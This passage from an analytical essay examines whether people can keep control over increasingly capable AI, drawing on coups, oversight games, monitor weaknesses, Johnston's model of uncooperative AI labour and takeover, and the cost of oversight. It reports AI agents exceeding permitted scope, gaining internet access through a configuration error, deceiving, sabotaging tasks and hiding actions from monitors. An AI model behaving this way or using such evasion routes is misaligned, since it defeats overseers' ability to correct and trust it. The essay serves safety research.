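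These totals depend on definitions. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* records 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. Powell and Thyne include attempts by civilian elites within the state, and they count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. A country can recover from such a coup, so the figures don't measure the rate at which control is permanently lost. The high success rate also suggests that plotters wait until their chances look good, so a lack of attempts is limited reassurance, as it would be with an AI system that could wait for a better chance.

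Several things that keep armies obedient might be missing with AI. A general plotting a coup has to recruit other officers, any of whom could inform on him, whereas copies of one AI system might need no persuading. Soldiers are about as intelligent as the civilians who watch them, and often have family among those they would have to fire on. They also depend on civilians for food, fuel and pay. AI systems currently depend on people for power and hardware, but people could gradually give up that advantage, as in the earlier argument about self-sufficient machines.

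### When control becomes more expensive

In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), the political scientist Robert Gilpin argued that the cost of maintaining a dominant position in the world tends to rise faster than the means to pay for it. Rivals copy the dominant state's technology and methods, so it must spend more to stay ahead. Its allies leave much of the burden to it, and its own citizens want to consume more. His argument bears on whether control gets harder to afford, though it concerns a controlling party that starts out stronger and must pay to remain so.

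Gilpin's argument works even if the cost of dominance grows only slightly faster than national income. If dominance costs 5% of income, and the cost grows by 4% a year while income grows by 2%, the share of income spent on dominance doubles about every 36 years and reaches 40% in a little over a century. The share halves about every 36 years if the growth rates are reversed.

The main objection is that Gilpin described a tendency, so exhaustion isn't inevitable. The United States spent about 9% of its national output on the military in the late 1960s and has spent between 3% and 4% in recent years, yet it has remained the strongest military power. That is partly because its main rival collapsed first, which a dominant state can't count on. Gilpin also recognised that such a state could raise more resources or give up some of its commitments. His argument is still a reason to watch the two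 growth rates.

The parallel with AI is also loose. A dominant state can't decide whether its rivals will industrialise, but people do decide whether to build a more capable system. If they all agreed to pause, one source of rising costs would stop. If many developers compete, each is in much the same position as Gilpin's dominant state and has to keep improving its systems to avoid falling behind.

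Within a country, the closest measure of the continuing effort that control takes is guard labour, the share of the workforce employed to enforce order. Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev's *Guard Labor* (2006) uses a broad definition that includes supervisors as well as police, private guards and soldiers. It puts the US share at roughly a quarter in the early 2000s, several times the 1890 share. Petach and Wilson's *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States* (2024) uses a different definition, covering occupations devoted to getting work out of other people, and reports a rise from 19.5% in 1950 to 29.4% in 2017.

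This is a large increase, and the share of workers doing everything else fell by about an eighth, but output per worker grew by far more than was needed to make up for it. At the same pace, guards would take about another 140 years to become half the labour force. The figures probably also overstate the labour spent on enforcement, since supervisors spend much of their time on coordination that even willing employees would need.

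Petach and Wilson find more guard labour in places with greater income inequality and fewer union members. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that enforcement costs more where interests conflict more. Workers and their supervisors have similar abilities, so the finding isn't evidence about what happens when the supervised become much more capable than their supervisors. Workers also can't copy themselves, which keeps the number of people per guard fairly stable, while the number of AI systems per overseer may not be stable.

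### Safeguards that depend on the same ability

Human institutions usually rely on more than one safeguard. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) asks what would happen to these safeguards if the party under control were a superintelligence. He imagines one system with authority over a limited matter, such as verifying a treaty. Human institutions could override or dissolve it and would have to renew its mandate periodically. He also assumes the system is at least trying to do its job, so the difficulties he finds don't depend on hostile aims.

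Rost tests this arrangement on six dimensions:

- Legitimacy: could the system justify its authority to the people it governs?
- Accountability: could people make it explain itself, and impose consequences?
- Corrigibility: could people correct it or shut it down?
- Non-domination: could people effectively contest its decisions, so that it had no unchecked power to interfere with them?
- Subsidiarity: would its authority stay limited to matters that lower levels of government can't handle?
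- Resilience: would the rest of government keep working if the system failed?

Rost reports structural failures on four of these, which would persist however people built the system. Legitimacy and non-domination fail because people couldn't follow the system's reasoning or effectively contest its decisions, and Rost thinks solving this would take new political theory. Subsidiarity fails because governments would keep handing more work to a system that did it better than they could, and resilience fails because so much would depend on one system. He thinks better institutions might solve the problems with subsidiarity and resilience, for instance through independent review of the system's mandate or several systems that check one another. He classes the problems with accountability and corrigibility as mainly technical, so research might solve them.

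Some of this concerns whether a government has the right to put an AI system in authority, which is separate from whether it can set limits on the system and stop it. The finding more relevant to control is that safeguards that work independently in human institutions could fail together with a superintelligence. In Rost's example, a central bank's reasoning may be opaque, but legislators can still question and replace its officials. With a superintelligence, he argues, transparency, questioning and sanctions would all depend on whether the overseers could judge its performance for themselves. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of serious problems. All three would miss only one problem in a thousand if they failed independently, but they could miss one in ten if they failed for the same reason.

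In 458 BC the Romans gave Cincinnatus the emergency powers of a dictator, and he resigned after resolving a military crisis in sixteen days. According to Rost, such arrangements worked because the dictator's advantage was limited, his society expected him to step down, and he would have faced consequences if he had refused. All three conditions depended on other Romans being able to monitor and punish him, and Rost doubts that any of them would hold for a superintelligence.

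His conclusion follows partly from his definitions. He calls a capability gap "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough to sustain the usual safeguards, so we should expect safeguards that require evaluation to fail beyond that point. He doesn't show that every system more capable than its overseers would be beyond it. Legislators usually know less about monetary policy than central bankers do, but with the help of staff economists they can tell whether inflation has met its target. People could oversee a more capable AI system in the same way wherever they, or tools they trusted, could check its results without following all of its reasoning.

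## Can overseers keep up as the systems they oversee improve?

An overseer who could judge last year's AI system may be unable to judge this year's, unless the overseer's tools have improved too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* compares C_AI, the capabilities of AI systems that matter for people's safety, with C_control, people's combined capacity to understand, monitor, limit and interrupt those systems. The difference at time t is the capability-control gap:

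G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t).

Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can yet subtract one from the other. A widening gap also wouldn't prove that control was inadequate, since the safeguards may have had margin to spare, and a constant gap may already be unsafe. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines a related gap as the oversight that AI research needs minus the oversight it gets. Automating the research could widen or narrow this gap. Developers may also not use the oversight capacity they have, because of the cost or through negligence.

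Researchers have had more success with narrower questions, such as how often a weak model catches a stronger one in a game.

### Games between weak overseers and stronger systems

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had up to 14 language models play against one another in four games. In each game a "Guard" oversees and a "Houdini" tries to get past it. Each model has three Elo ratings, a kind of score that comes from chess. Its general rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, and stands in for overall capability. The other two show how well the model plays a particular game as Guard and as Houdini. If these are E_G for the Guard and E_H for its opponent, the Guard wins with probability

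1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a Guard 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven.

Engels and colleagues then looked at how the game ratings rise with the general rating. They expected no improvement among models too weak to play, then a steady rise, then no further improvement once models play perfectly. Ratings in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy roughly followed this pattern. The slope of the steady rise shows how much each side gains from being more capable.

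| Game | The overseer's task | Who gains more from capability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer among six players | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberately hidden flaw in a program | Overseen system | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Overseer | 9.4% |

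The last column shows the chance that oversight succeeds when the overseen system's general rating is 400 points above the overseer's. Debate's 51.7% is by far the highest, but it is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. In Wargames, more capable models were no better at escaping, so the low figure there must come from the overseer's weakness and from rules that favour escape.

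In Backdoor Code, the overseen system gains more from capability than the overseer does, which could be a problem for plans to have weaker models check AI-written software. The stronger models gained because they more often produced a flawed program that worked as intended, but they didn't hide the flaws any better. Once nearly all their attempts worked, further capability would stop helping them in this game unless they also learned to hide flaws better.

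These percentages are extrapolations, because the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart and Engels and colleagues extended their fitted lines to reach a gap of 400. They ran most of the games between February and April 2025, and the strongest model was a version of GPT-4o, which is far behind current systems. The models deceived because a prompt told them to, and a system with its own aims might behave differently. Many of the hidden flaws would have been obvious to a person, and role-playing an escape is much easier than escaping. Two later papers discuss the framework but study different problems. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) studies deception in negotiations, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) studies how to supervise agents that take many actions in a row.

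A 10% success rate would be worse if overseers could not recover from a failure. If a system commits ten small violations and each has an independent 10% chance of detection, overseers have about a 65% chance of catching at least one. They could then investigate and correct the system. But if the first violation is enough to end human control, later checks are no use.

### Passing trust up a chain

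Overseers could cover a 400-point gap in several smaller steps. A trusted weak model could check a slightly stronger one, and if the stronger model passed, it would become the trusted overseer of the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. The success rates in the table already assume the best number of steps for each game.

Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain holds is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose both sides gain equally from capability, the overseer has an 800-point advantage when the two are equally capable, and the target system is 800 points more capable than the first overseer. With a single check, the advantage and the gap cancel out, so the overseer has a 50% chance of success. With five checks, each overseer faces a system 160 points above it and wins about 97.5% of the time, so the whole chain holds about 88%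 of the time.

Without the built-in advantage, a single check would work about 1% of the time and the five-step chain about 0.2%, because more steps would only give the overseers more chances to lose. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend designing oversight tasks so that overseers start ahead and gain more from extra capability than the systems they check.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent. But a disloyal model that goes undetected becomes the overseer of the next model, and it may approve that one even if it is disloyal too. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors either compound or shrink.

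They also extend the idea to repeated risks. Suppose that people face a test of this kind at regular intervals τ, and that each time they have a probability p of losing control for good. The chance that they still have control after time t is

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ).

If p is 10% and a test comes every year, people have an even chance of keeping control for about 6.6 years. With a test every six months, that falls to about 3.3 years. Slower releases lose this advantage if waiting twice as long makes each new system a much bigger jump and p rises to match. Engels and colleagues hope to estimate p from more realistic tests, and the failure rates in the table are not suitable for this formula.

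### Why monitors miss things

*The Oversight Gap* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that weak overseers fail because they aren't clever enough. It compares nine language models, working as safety monitors, with the best result any monitor could have achieved. The models fell 30 to 49 percentage points short, and there was no sign in this small sample that the more capable ones did better. A 20-line program matched the best possible result. When the researchers told seven of the models what to compare, their average score rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the gap between them and the best possible result.

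So overseers may sometimes improve a great deal with better instructions, without becoming more capable. But someone has to know what to compare. The researchers in this experiment knew because they had designed the test, but people overseeing a system that works in unfamiliar ways might not.

Finding out what to look for takes research, and the research may get harder as it goes on. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) includes a simple model of this. Let A be the capability of AI, S the ability of overseers, and θ the share of labour that developers divert to oversight research. In one example, oversight improves at the rate

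S′ = θA / S.

Overseers' ability, S, gets harder to improve as it rises, because the easy discoveries come first. Suppose AI capability, A, grows at a steady percentage rate. If the share of labour devoted to oversight, θ, stays fixed, S grows in the long run only as the square root of A, so overseers become ten times as able while AI becomes a hundred times as capable. To keep S in proportion to A, developers would have to raise θ as fast as A grows. If they started at 5%, oversight would need all the labour by the time A had grown 20-fold, and S could not keep pace with A after that.

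This is the exhaustion claim in mathematical form, but it depends on how quickly the research gets harder. If S′ were θA, a constant share would let overseers keep pace forever. The example's exponents are assumptions, and *The Singularity Has a Distribution* recommends measuring the returns to oversight research as well as its budget. The example also assumes that S/A measures whether oversight is adequate, but as with Ashby's law, overseers may need to keep up only where the differences matter.

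### Cooperative and uncooperative labour

These approaches leave out something important, which is that overseers increasingly rely on AI systems to build their monitoring tools. If those systems became less cooperative, the tools could get worse just when people needed them most. EleutherAI's *dynamical models of ai governability*, written mainly by David Johnston with substantial help from AI systems, models this loop. (EleutherAI is a non-profit AI research group.)

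Johnston divides the AI labour used to build new AI into two pools. Uncooperative labour is work that a thorough later audit would flag as misbehaviour and that tends to make future systems misbehave. The rest is cooperative. He counts tasks rather than systems, so a single model might be uncooperative in 5% of its work. Human labour stays constant while AI labour grows.

Let q be the uncooperative share of AI labour and h the amount of human labour relative to AI labour. The main equations, with some of the symbols simplified, are

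q′ = γ(F_u/F − q)

F_u = (1 − O)(L + rq)

L = k(1 − q) + k_h h.

F is all new labour, and F_u is the uncooperative part of it. The share q moves towards the uncooperative share of new labour at a speed γ, which depends on how quickly new systems replace old ones. L is leakage, the uncooperative labour that cooperative AI systems and people produce by accident, at rates k and k_h respectively. Uncooperative labour also reproduces itself, and r is how well it does so compared with cooperative labour. O is the fraction of misbehaviour that developers have found and fixed, and those fixes reduce both leakage and this self-reproduction by the same fraction.

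A prime here means the rate of change each time AI labour grows by a factor of about 2.7, rather than per year. If AI labour grows faster or slower, the model therefore passes through the same states at a different speed.

O depends on a race between monitoring and evasion:

O = s / (b + s + e)

b′ = F_m/F − ρb − b

s′ = ρb − s

e′ = F_e/F − e.

Here s is the stock of problems that developers have found and fixed, b is the stock they have found but not fixed, and e is the stock of blind spots and methods of evasion. Developers fix known problems at the rate ρ. Each of the last three equations ends with a term for the growth of AI labour, because any existing stock covers a smaller share of that labour as it grows. Even if no system tried to evade them, developers would have to keep finding problems to maintain their coverage.

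New monitoring and new blind spots arise as

F_m = c(1 − q + h)

F_e = c₀F + acq.

Cooperative AI and people both produce monitoring at a rate *c*. Blind spots grow partly because more automation is harder to watch (the *c₀F* term) and partly because uncooperative labour works on evasion. Johnston's central value for *a* is 2, so a unit of uncooperative labour produces evasion twice as fast as a unit of cooperative labour produces monitoring.

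### The central run

The central run begins with 5% of AI labour uncooperative and human labour worth five times as much as AI labour. About a year later, the two kinds of labour are worth the same. About 1.4 years after that, the uncooperative share passes 10%, which Johnston somewhat arbitrarily treats as the line for high risk. The share takes more than five years from the point of equality to pass 20%, and it settles near 25%.

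A simplified case helps explain why the share rises. Suppose that people no longer contribute, that uncooperative labour reproduces exactly as well as cooperative labour, and that fixing a problem destroys no useful output. Then the share settles at

q = (1 − O)k / (1 − (1 − O)(1 − k)).

If leakage k is 5% and O is 30%, q is about 10%. If O is only 10%, q is about 31%. Johnston's central estimates for today are a leakage of 6.2% and an O of 28%, which give about 14%. So the share would almost triple from its present 5% even if developers kept fixing the same fraction of problems. People do most of the work today, which dilutes the effect of uncooperative systems on their successors, but that dilution fades as AI does more of the work.

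The result is worse in the full model because O falls too, as uncooperative labour works on evasion and less cooperative labour is left to build monitoring. With the central values, the equations give an O of about 19% once the share settles near 25%.

This feedback can also tip the model into takeover, where nearly all AI labour becomes uncooperative. In the simplified case with 5% leakage, lowering O from 30% to 20% raises the uncooperative share from about 10% to 17%. Lowering it to 10% raises the share to 31%, and with no fixes, all AI labour ends up uncooperative. Each further loss of oversight raises the share by more than the one before, and in the full model a larger share then causes more loss of oversight.

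At the central values, the feedback is too weak to run away, so the share settles back after a small disturbance. In the terms used earlier, control needs upkeep but isn't unstable. But if uncooperative labour reproduces only 3–4% more effectively than cooperative labour, the stable point disappears and the model ends in takeover.

### What would keep the share low

Any one of four changes to the central run would hold the uncooperative share below 10%:

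- Leakage from AI systems is below about 3%, half the central estimate.
- Uncooperative labour reproduces less than 70% as well as cooperative labour.
- Monitoring is about three times as effective relative to evasion and growing complexity.
- Developers fix known problems about six times as fast.

The first two would mostly be good luck. The third could happen because developers invest more or because monitoring is easier than Johnston assumed. Faster fixing alone has limited value, because developers can fix only what they have found. Even an extremely high fix rate leaves the share at about 8%. Changing only the human inputs, such as how carefully people work today, doesn't alter the long-run result, because human labour becomes a negligible part of the total.

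Johnston also tries a much higher leakage, 90%, to represent *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a new AI system abruptly turns against its developers. Keeping the uncooperative share just above 10% would then take a 30-fold increase in both monitoring and the speed of fixing.

No single moment decides the outcome in any of these runs. Nothing special happens when AI labour overtakes human labour, and the forces that determine the result operate both before and long after that point. The model has no day on which people hand over AI development, so those who plan to get AI into good shape by then would have to keep managing the process. But Johnston points out that the smoothness comes partly from holding the parameters constant. A sudden rise in leakage would cause a sudden failure.

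Failure can also be much faster than in the central run. Johnston drew hundreds of parameter sets from the ranges he considers plausible, and in about 35% of them the uncooperative share stayed below 10% in the long run. Among those where it ended above 20%, the fastest quarter passed 20% within about five months of AI labour overtaking human labour, while the slowest quarter took more than three years.

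### How good are the numbers?

The best-supported figure is the rate of misbehaviour that developers observe. OpenAI's monitors flagged deception in about 4.8% of one model's production traffic and 1.6% of a later model's. Google DeepMind found sabotage in 2–3% of simulated coding and research tasks. Johnston settles on a rate of 2.5%.

To estimate the actual rate of misbehaviour from the observed rate, Johnston needs to know what fraction goes unseen, which nobody has measured directly. In experiments, monitors caught between about 30% and 90% of AI agents pursuing hidden side tasks. His central estimate is that half of misbehaviour is seen, which makes the true rate 5%. He calculates the fix rate from Anthropic's published audits, in which scores for known kinds of misbehaviour halve about every four months. With AI labour doubling every five months, developers have fixed about 56% of the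 problems they have found, or about 28% of all problems.

He then calculates the leakage rate that would keep misbehaviour at about its present level, so the result is very sensitive to the starting figure. If the true rate of misbehaviour today were 2.5% instead of 5%, the same method would give a leakage of about 3%, and the central run would end near the 10% line rather than at 25%. The evidence doesn't rule out the lower starting rate. The sabotage rate in DeepMind's tests fell to a fraction of a percent when testers made the scenarios more natural. But models tend to cheat more on difficult problems, which are common in AI research.

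The values for self-propagation and evasion have even less support. Johnston sets r at 1 because he sees no strong reason to favour either side, and says he has no strong reason to choose 2 rather than 10 for the evasion advantage. A 3–4% change in r tips the model's outcome, and nobody knows r to within 30%, so we can't use the model to judge whether takeover is likely. Johnston gives its outputs little weight as predictions.

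A chatbot that deceives a user today usually doesn't affect how developers train the next chatbot. Johnston nevertheless treats all observed misbehaviour as self-propagating, because he expects more of it to become so. If only a tenth of it were self-propagating, uncooperative labour would settle at about 1.5% of the total.

The model holds the rates of leakage, self-propagation and fixing constant, although all three would probably change as AI improved. Variation worsens outcomes in the model because a temporary advantage for the uncooperative side can cause lasting damage, while an equally large advantage for the cooperative side adds little safety. When Johnston let leakage and self-propagation fluctuate, the fraction of sampled runs that stayed below 10% fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%, depending on the size and type of the fluctuations.

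The model also assumes that developers don't change their policy, even if they observe a great deal of misbehaviour. Real developers might move staff and computing power into safety work, or stop. A large uncooperative pool might also attack the cooperative one instead of just hiding from it. For these reasons Johnston considers the model least reliable when the uncooperative share is high, which is where the takeover results lie. The model gives better support to the claim that a modest loss of oversight can lead to further loss than to any particular figure for how much AI labour would end up uncooperative.

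Finally, in the model, fixes are never applied to cooperative work by mistake. Real monitors raise false alarms, which waste staff time and block useful output. Johnston therefore calls the model poorly suited to capturing the cost of control. The equations can't be used to determine whether tripling the effectiveness of monitoring would be cheap or ruinously expensive.

### Would anyone see it coming?

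EleutherAI hopes that models of this kind could become part of an early-warning system for loss of control. In Johnston's sampled runs, the outcome can be predicted somewhat by comparing observed misbehaviour when AI labour equals human labour with its current level. If misbehaviour is no higher than now, the chance of a good outcome rises from 35% to 60%. If it is higher, the chance falls to 29%. The same test separates the runs better when there is five times as much AI labour as human labour, with chances of 79% and 22%.

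The test works because uncooperative systems have to operate before they can develop new ways of hiding, and monitors see some of what they do in the meantime. A sudden jump in uncooperative labour should therefore produce a visible temporary rise in observed misbehaviour, even if monitors catch only a tenth of the misbehaviour. A gradual increase might produce no such signal. For every good run in the sample, there was a bad run whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good run's indefinitely, so in Johnston's words "a clean record never certifies safety". High readings are much more informative, because observed misbehaviour of 20% would mean that the true rate was at least that high.

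Developers could estimate how much today's audits miss by testing old models with newer audits. Suppose an audit found misbehaviour in 2% of a model's tasks, and later audits of the same model on the same kinds of task found 3%, 3.8%, 4% and 4%. The levelling-off would suggest that the true rate was about 4% and that the original audit had caught half. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* recommends archiving models, audit tools and the context in which developers used them, so that later researchers can repeat the tests.

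The model correctly implies that newer audits find more misbehaviour in old AI models, as Anthropic's published results tend to show. This only weakly confirms the model, because better audits would find more under almost any theory. Audits that had merely become quicker to label behaviour as misbehaviour would also find more, so researchers need to track false alarms too. A riskier prediction is that, if developers put no more effort into safety, observed misbehaviour will start to bend upwards as AI takes over more of the work. Researchers should then also find misbehaviour passing from one AI model to the next.

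Retrospective audits give late results, and as with the stick and the aircraft, the later the information arrives, the more slowly a problem must grow for correction to work. Johnston's proposed system would have a green zone, where nearly all AI labour is cooperative, an orange buffer zone, where developers would have to act to get back to green, and a red zone, where the system's readings would not be guaranteed to be accurate. The system is meant to keep AI development from leaving a good state, so developers would need other evidence that they were in one at the start. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a different approach to early warning, borrowed from the "indications and warning" method that intelligence agencies use.

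The patient system described earlier is the hardest case for any such scheme. Johnston argues that if nearly all AI labour is cooperative, a few patient systems would struggle to sabotage the research that might expose them. He also expects cooperative systems, with far more resources, to discover most ways of spreading misbehaviour before uncooperative ones do. Both arguments are reasonable, but he doesn't claim they are conclusive. They depend on uncooperative systems being few and no more capable than the systems looking for them, so they would be much weaker for a new model well ahead of all its predecessors.

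## What does oversight cost today, and is the cost rising or falling?

Johnston's model contains no prices, and developers have published only scattered ones. These suggest that some individual checks have become much cheaper while developers apply checks to far more of the work. No developer appears to publish a running total of its spending on oversight, so outsiders can't tell whether that spending is growing faster than the developer's business.

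Oversight has running costs in computing power, people's attention, delay and forgone uses. It also has one-off costs, such as building a secure research environment or testing a new safeguard. If AI does twice as much work, a developer can spread a one-off cost over twice as much work, but it needs twice as much of whatever each task requires. Some one-off costs recur with every new model, though, so a developer that releases models more often incurs them more often.

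### Computing

The clearest evidence that a safeguard's overhead can fall comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic uses automated filters, called classifiers, to screen conversations for dangerous requests, mainly about chemical, biological and similar weapons. The first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions) from 86% to 4.4%. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, running the model with these classifiers took 23.7% more computing than running it alone. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, too little to be statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

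Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the 2026 successor adds about 1% to computing and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. The computing overhead therefore fell by about 96%, and the safeguard also became more accurate. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts to get past it and found one serious weakness. An intermediate version more than halved the number of successful jailbreaks but increased computing by 50%, so engineers then had to reduce the computing it used. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the technical paper, reports that the finished system needs 40 times less computing than the team's own baseline.

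These are Anthropic's measurements of its own product, and the 1% is an estimate for one model's traffic. The testing took about as many hours as one person works in a year, which is trivial for a company of this size if the testing only has to be done once.

But the classifiers deal with users who ask for dangerous help. They aren't meant to catch an AI agent that exceeds its permissions, and watching agents currently takes much more computing. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* estimated that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference (running a model to produce output) that it watches, with large differences between workloads. The 1% and 20% figures don't show that oversight in general now takes more computing, because they come from different companies guarding against different things. They do show how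 a new kind of risk can add to the computing needed for oversight just after engineers have reduced the amount needed for an older one.

Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* estimates that OpenAI spent $4 billion on inference computing between August and December 2025 and took in $6 billion. If a safeguard had covered all that computing, a 1% overhead would have cost $40 million and a 20% overhead $800 million, or about 13% of revenue. This is a rough illustration, since OpenAI's 20% figure is for monitoring that it introduced later and for other work. Still, a company could keep paying a bill of that size, provided the percentage stopped rising.

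The share of a developer's total computing used for monitoring also depends on how much of its work it monitors. OpenAI used to focus its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest. By August 2026, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a more capable model, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company didn't disclose what share of its total computing this monitoring covers.

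Monitoring can add more to a developer's computing even as it becomes more efficient. Suppose a developer monitors a tenth of its computing at an overhead of 20%, which adds 2% to the total. If engineers halve the overhead but the developer extends monitoring to half of its computing, monitoring adds 5%. Something like this may be happening at OpenAI. When it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI extended monitoring to all external use of the model with tools, "with significant compute cost". It also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, so each unit of monitoring may have revealed less.

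### Attention

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

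Developers began using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare each one's output before and after with that of colleagues whose habits hadn't changed in the same months. Average output rose to 2.09 times its early-2025 level, but AI use probably doesn't explain all of that increase. The researchers more cautiously estimate that AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46. Even this figure is uncertain, because developers weren't randomly assigned to use AI.

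The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many changes as before but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

| | Before the push | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

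People at the company were reviewing more changes in total but a smaller share of them. If they reviewed 68% of a volume 3.1 times as large, they reviewed roughly 2.4 times as many changes as before, and the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

Most of the additional human reviews were approvals without comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so it seems unlikely that reviewers had time to read all these changes carefully, though some may have done so and had nothing to say.

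The lighter review did no obvious damage. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes did not seem to need more follow-up fixes. Perhaps people had been reviewing more than necessary, or the AI reviewers were good substitutes. He and colleagues take the figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that they wouldn't show slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain. The figures are less reassuring about control, because developers reverse changes when they notice faults, and a system that was hiding something would try to produce faults they didn't notice.

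That evidence comes from one company that was unusually enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on spending for AI tools. Evidence from elsewhere is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations involved in AI. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use, a rate that had hardly moved since early 2024. The rate for changes that did show signs of AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared once the analysis weighted the figures by contributor. At the software company, too, a developer's AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as the same developer's other changes. Reviewers therefore seem to miss AI-written changes because there are too many to review in the time they have, rather than because AI wrote them.

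Reviewers looked at fewer than 30% of the changes from people who run whole fleets of AI agents, a way of working that may become more common. The share was already only about 50% for the same people in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so part of the difference between them and other developers comes from who they are. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports less scrutiny in the open-source projects it covers, where most changes that people made with AI were accepted without explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got these changes approved faster than core members did, although a careful project would want the reverse.

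Hiring more reviewers would help, but paying for more hours doesn't guarantee more attention. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that effective oversight needs dedicated people with suitable training, enough time and the power to intervene. Even then, overseers miss errors and sometimes replace a correct output with a wrong one. The worst arrangement makes someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it, which creates an illusion of control. A reviewer who has an "approve" button but twice the previous workload is close to that position.

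Their framework also has several layers. One group watches individual outputs as they appear, another looks for patterns over weeks, and a third checks that the organisation is following the rules. Each layer needs its own experts. Public authorities need experts too, and Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, think governments are struggling to pay for them.

Responding to alarms also takes staff time. When OpenAI's monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. Ten such alarms a day could take up to five hours from each team. The number of alarms, which OpenAI's August account doesn't include, therefore matters as much as the computing bill.

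### Delay

Oversight routinely causes some delay. At the software company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. Developers can shorten this delay by letting the work go ahead and checking it afterwards. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI hardware that surveys current safeguards, notes that OpenAI sometimes runs its slower safety checks in the background so that users don't have to wait. It observes that nearly every such saving brings a loss somewhere else. In this case, a check that finishes after the action can no longer prevent it.

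The larger delays came in 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing went beyond their permitted scope in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters for any work that could execute code or reach the internet, then let this work resume gradually. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. On 18 August, its largest planned training run and a significant amount of other work with Astra were still on hold. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no sum. It later pointed out that the pause had not halted all research.

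In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October.

The two training pauses add up to 25 days. A developer that lost that much time once a year would give up about 7% of its training time, a loss that would be ordinary in many industries. If it lost 25 days every quarter, it would give up 27%. Whether to treat such pauses as one-off losses therefore depends on how often new capabilities reveal new problems. In another case in 2026, OpenAI had already paused internal access to a model built to work alone for very long periods, because the model behaved in unwanted ways that the existing tests had missed. The company wrote new tests, strengthened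 the safeguards and then restored access under monitoring.

OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company expected the model to be a major improvement, especially on tasks without human help. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, so customers waiting for a better Astra got one two and a half to seven weeks late, depending on when in October the launch would have been.

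That short delay does not reflect everything needed to make the systems safe to use. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but three weeks after training resumed, they had not verified the fixes. Checking them properly would have taken more time.

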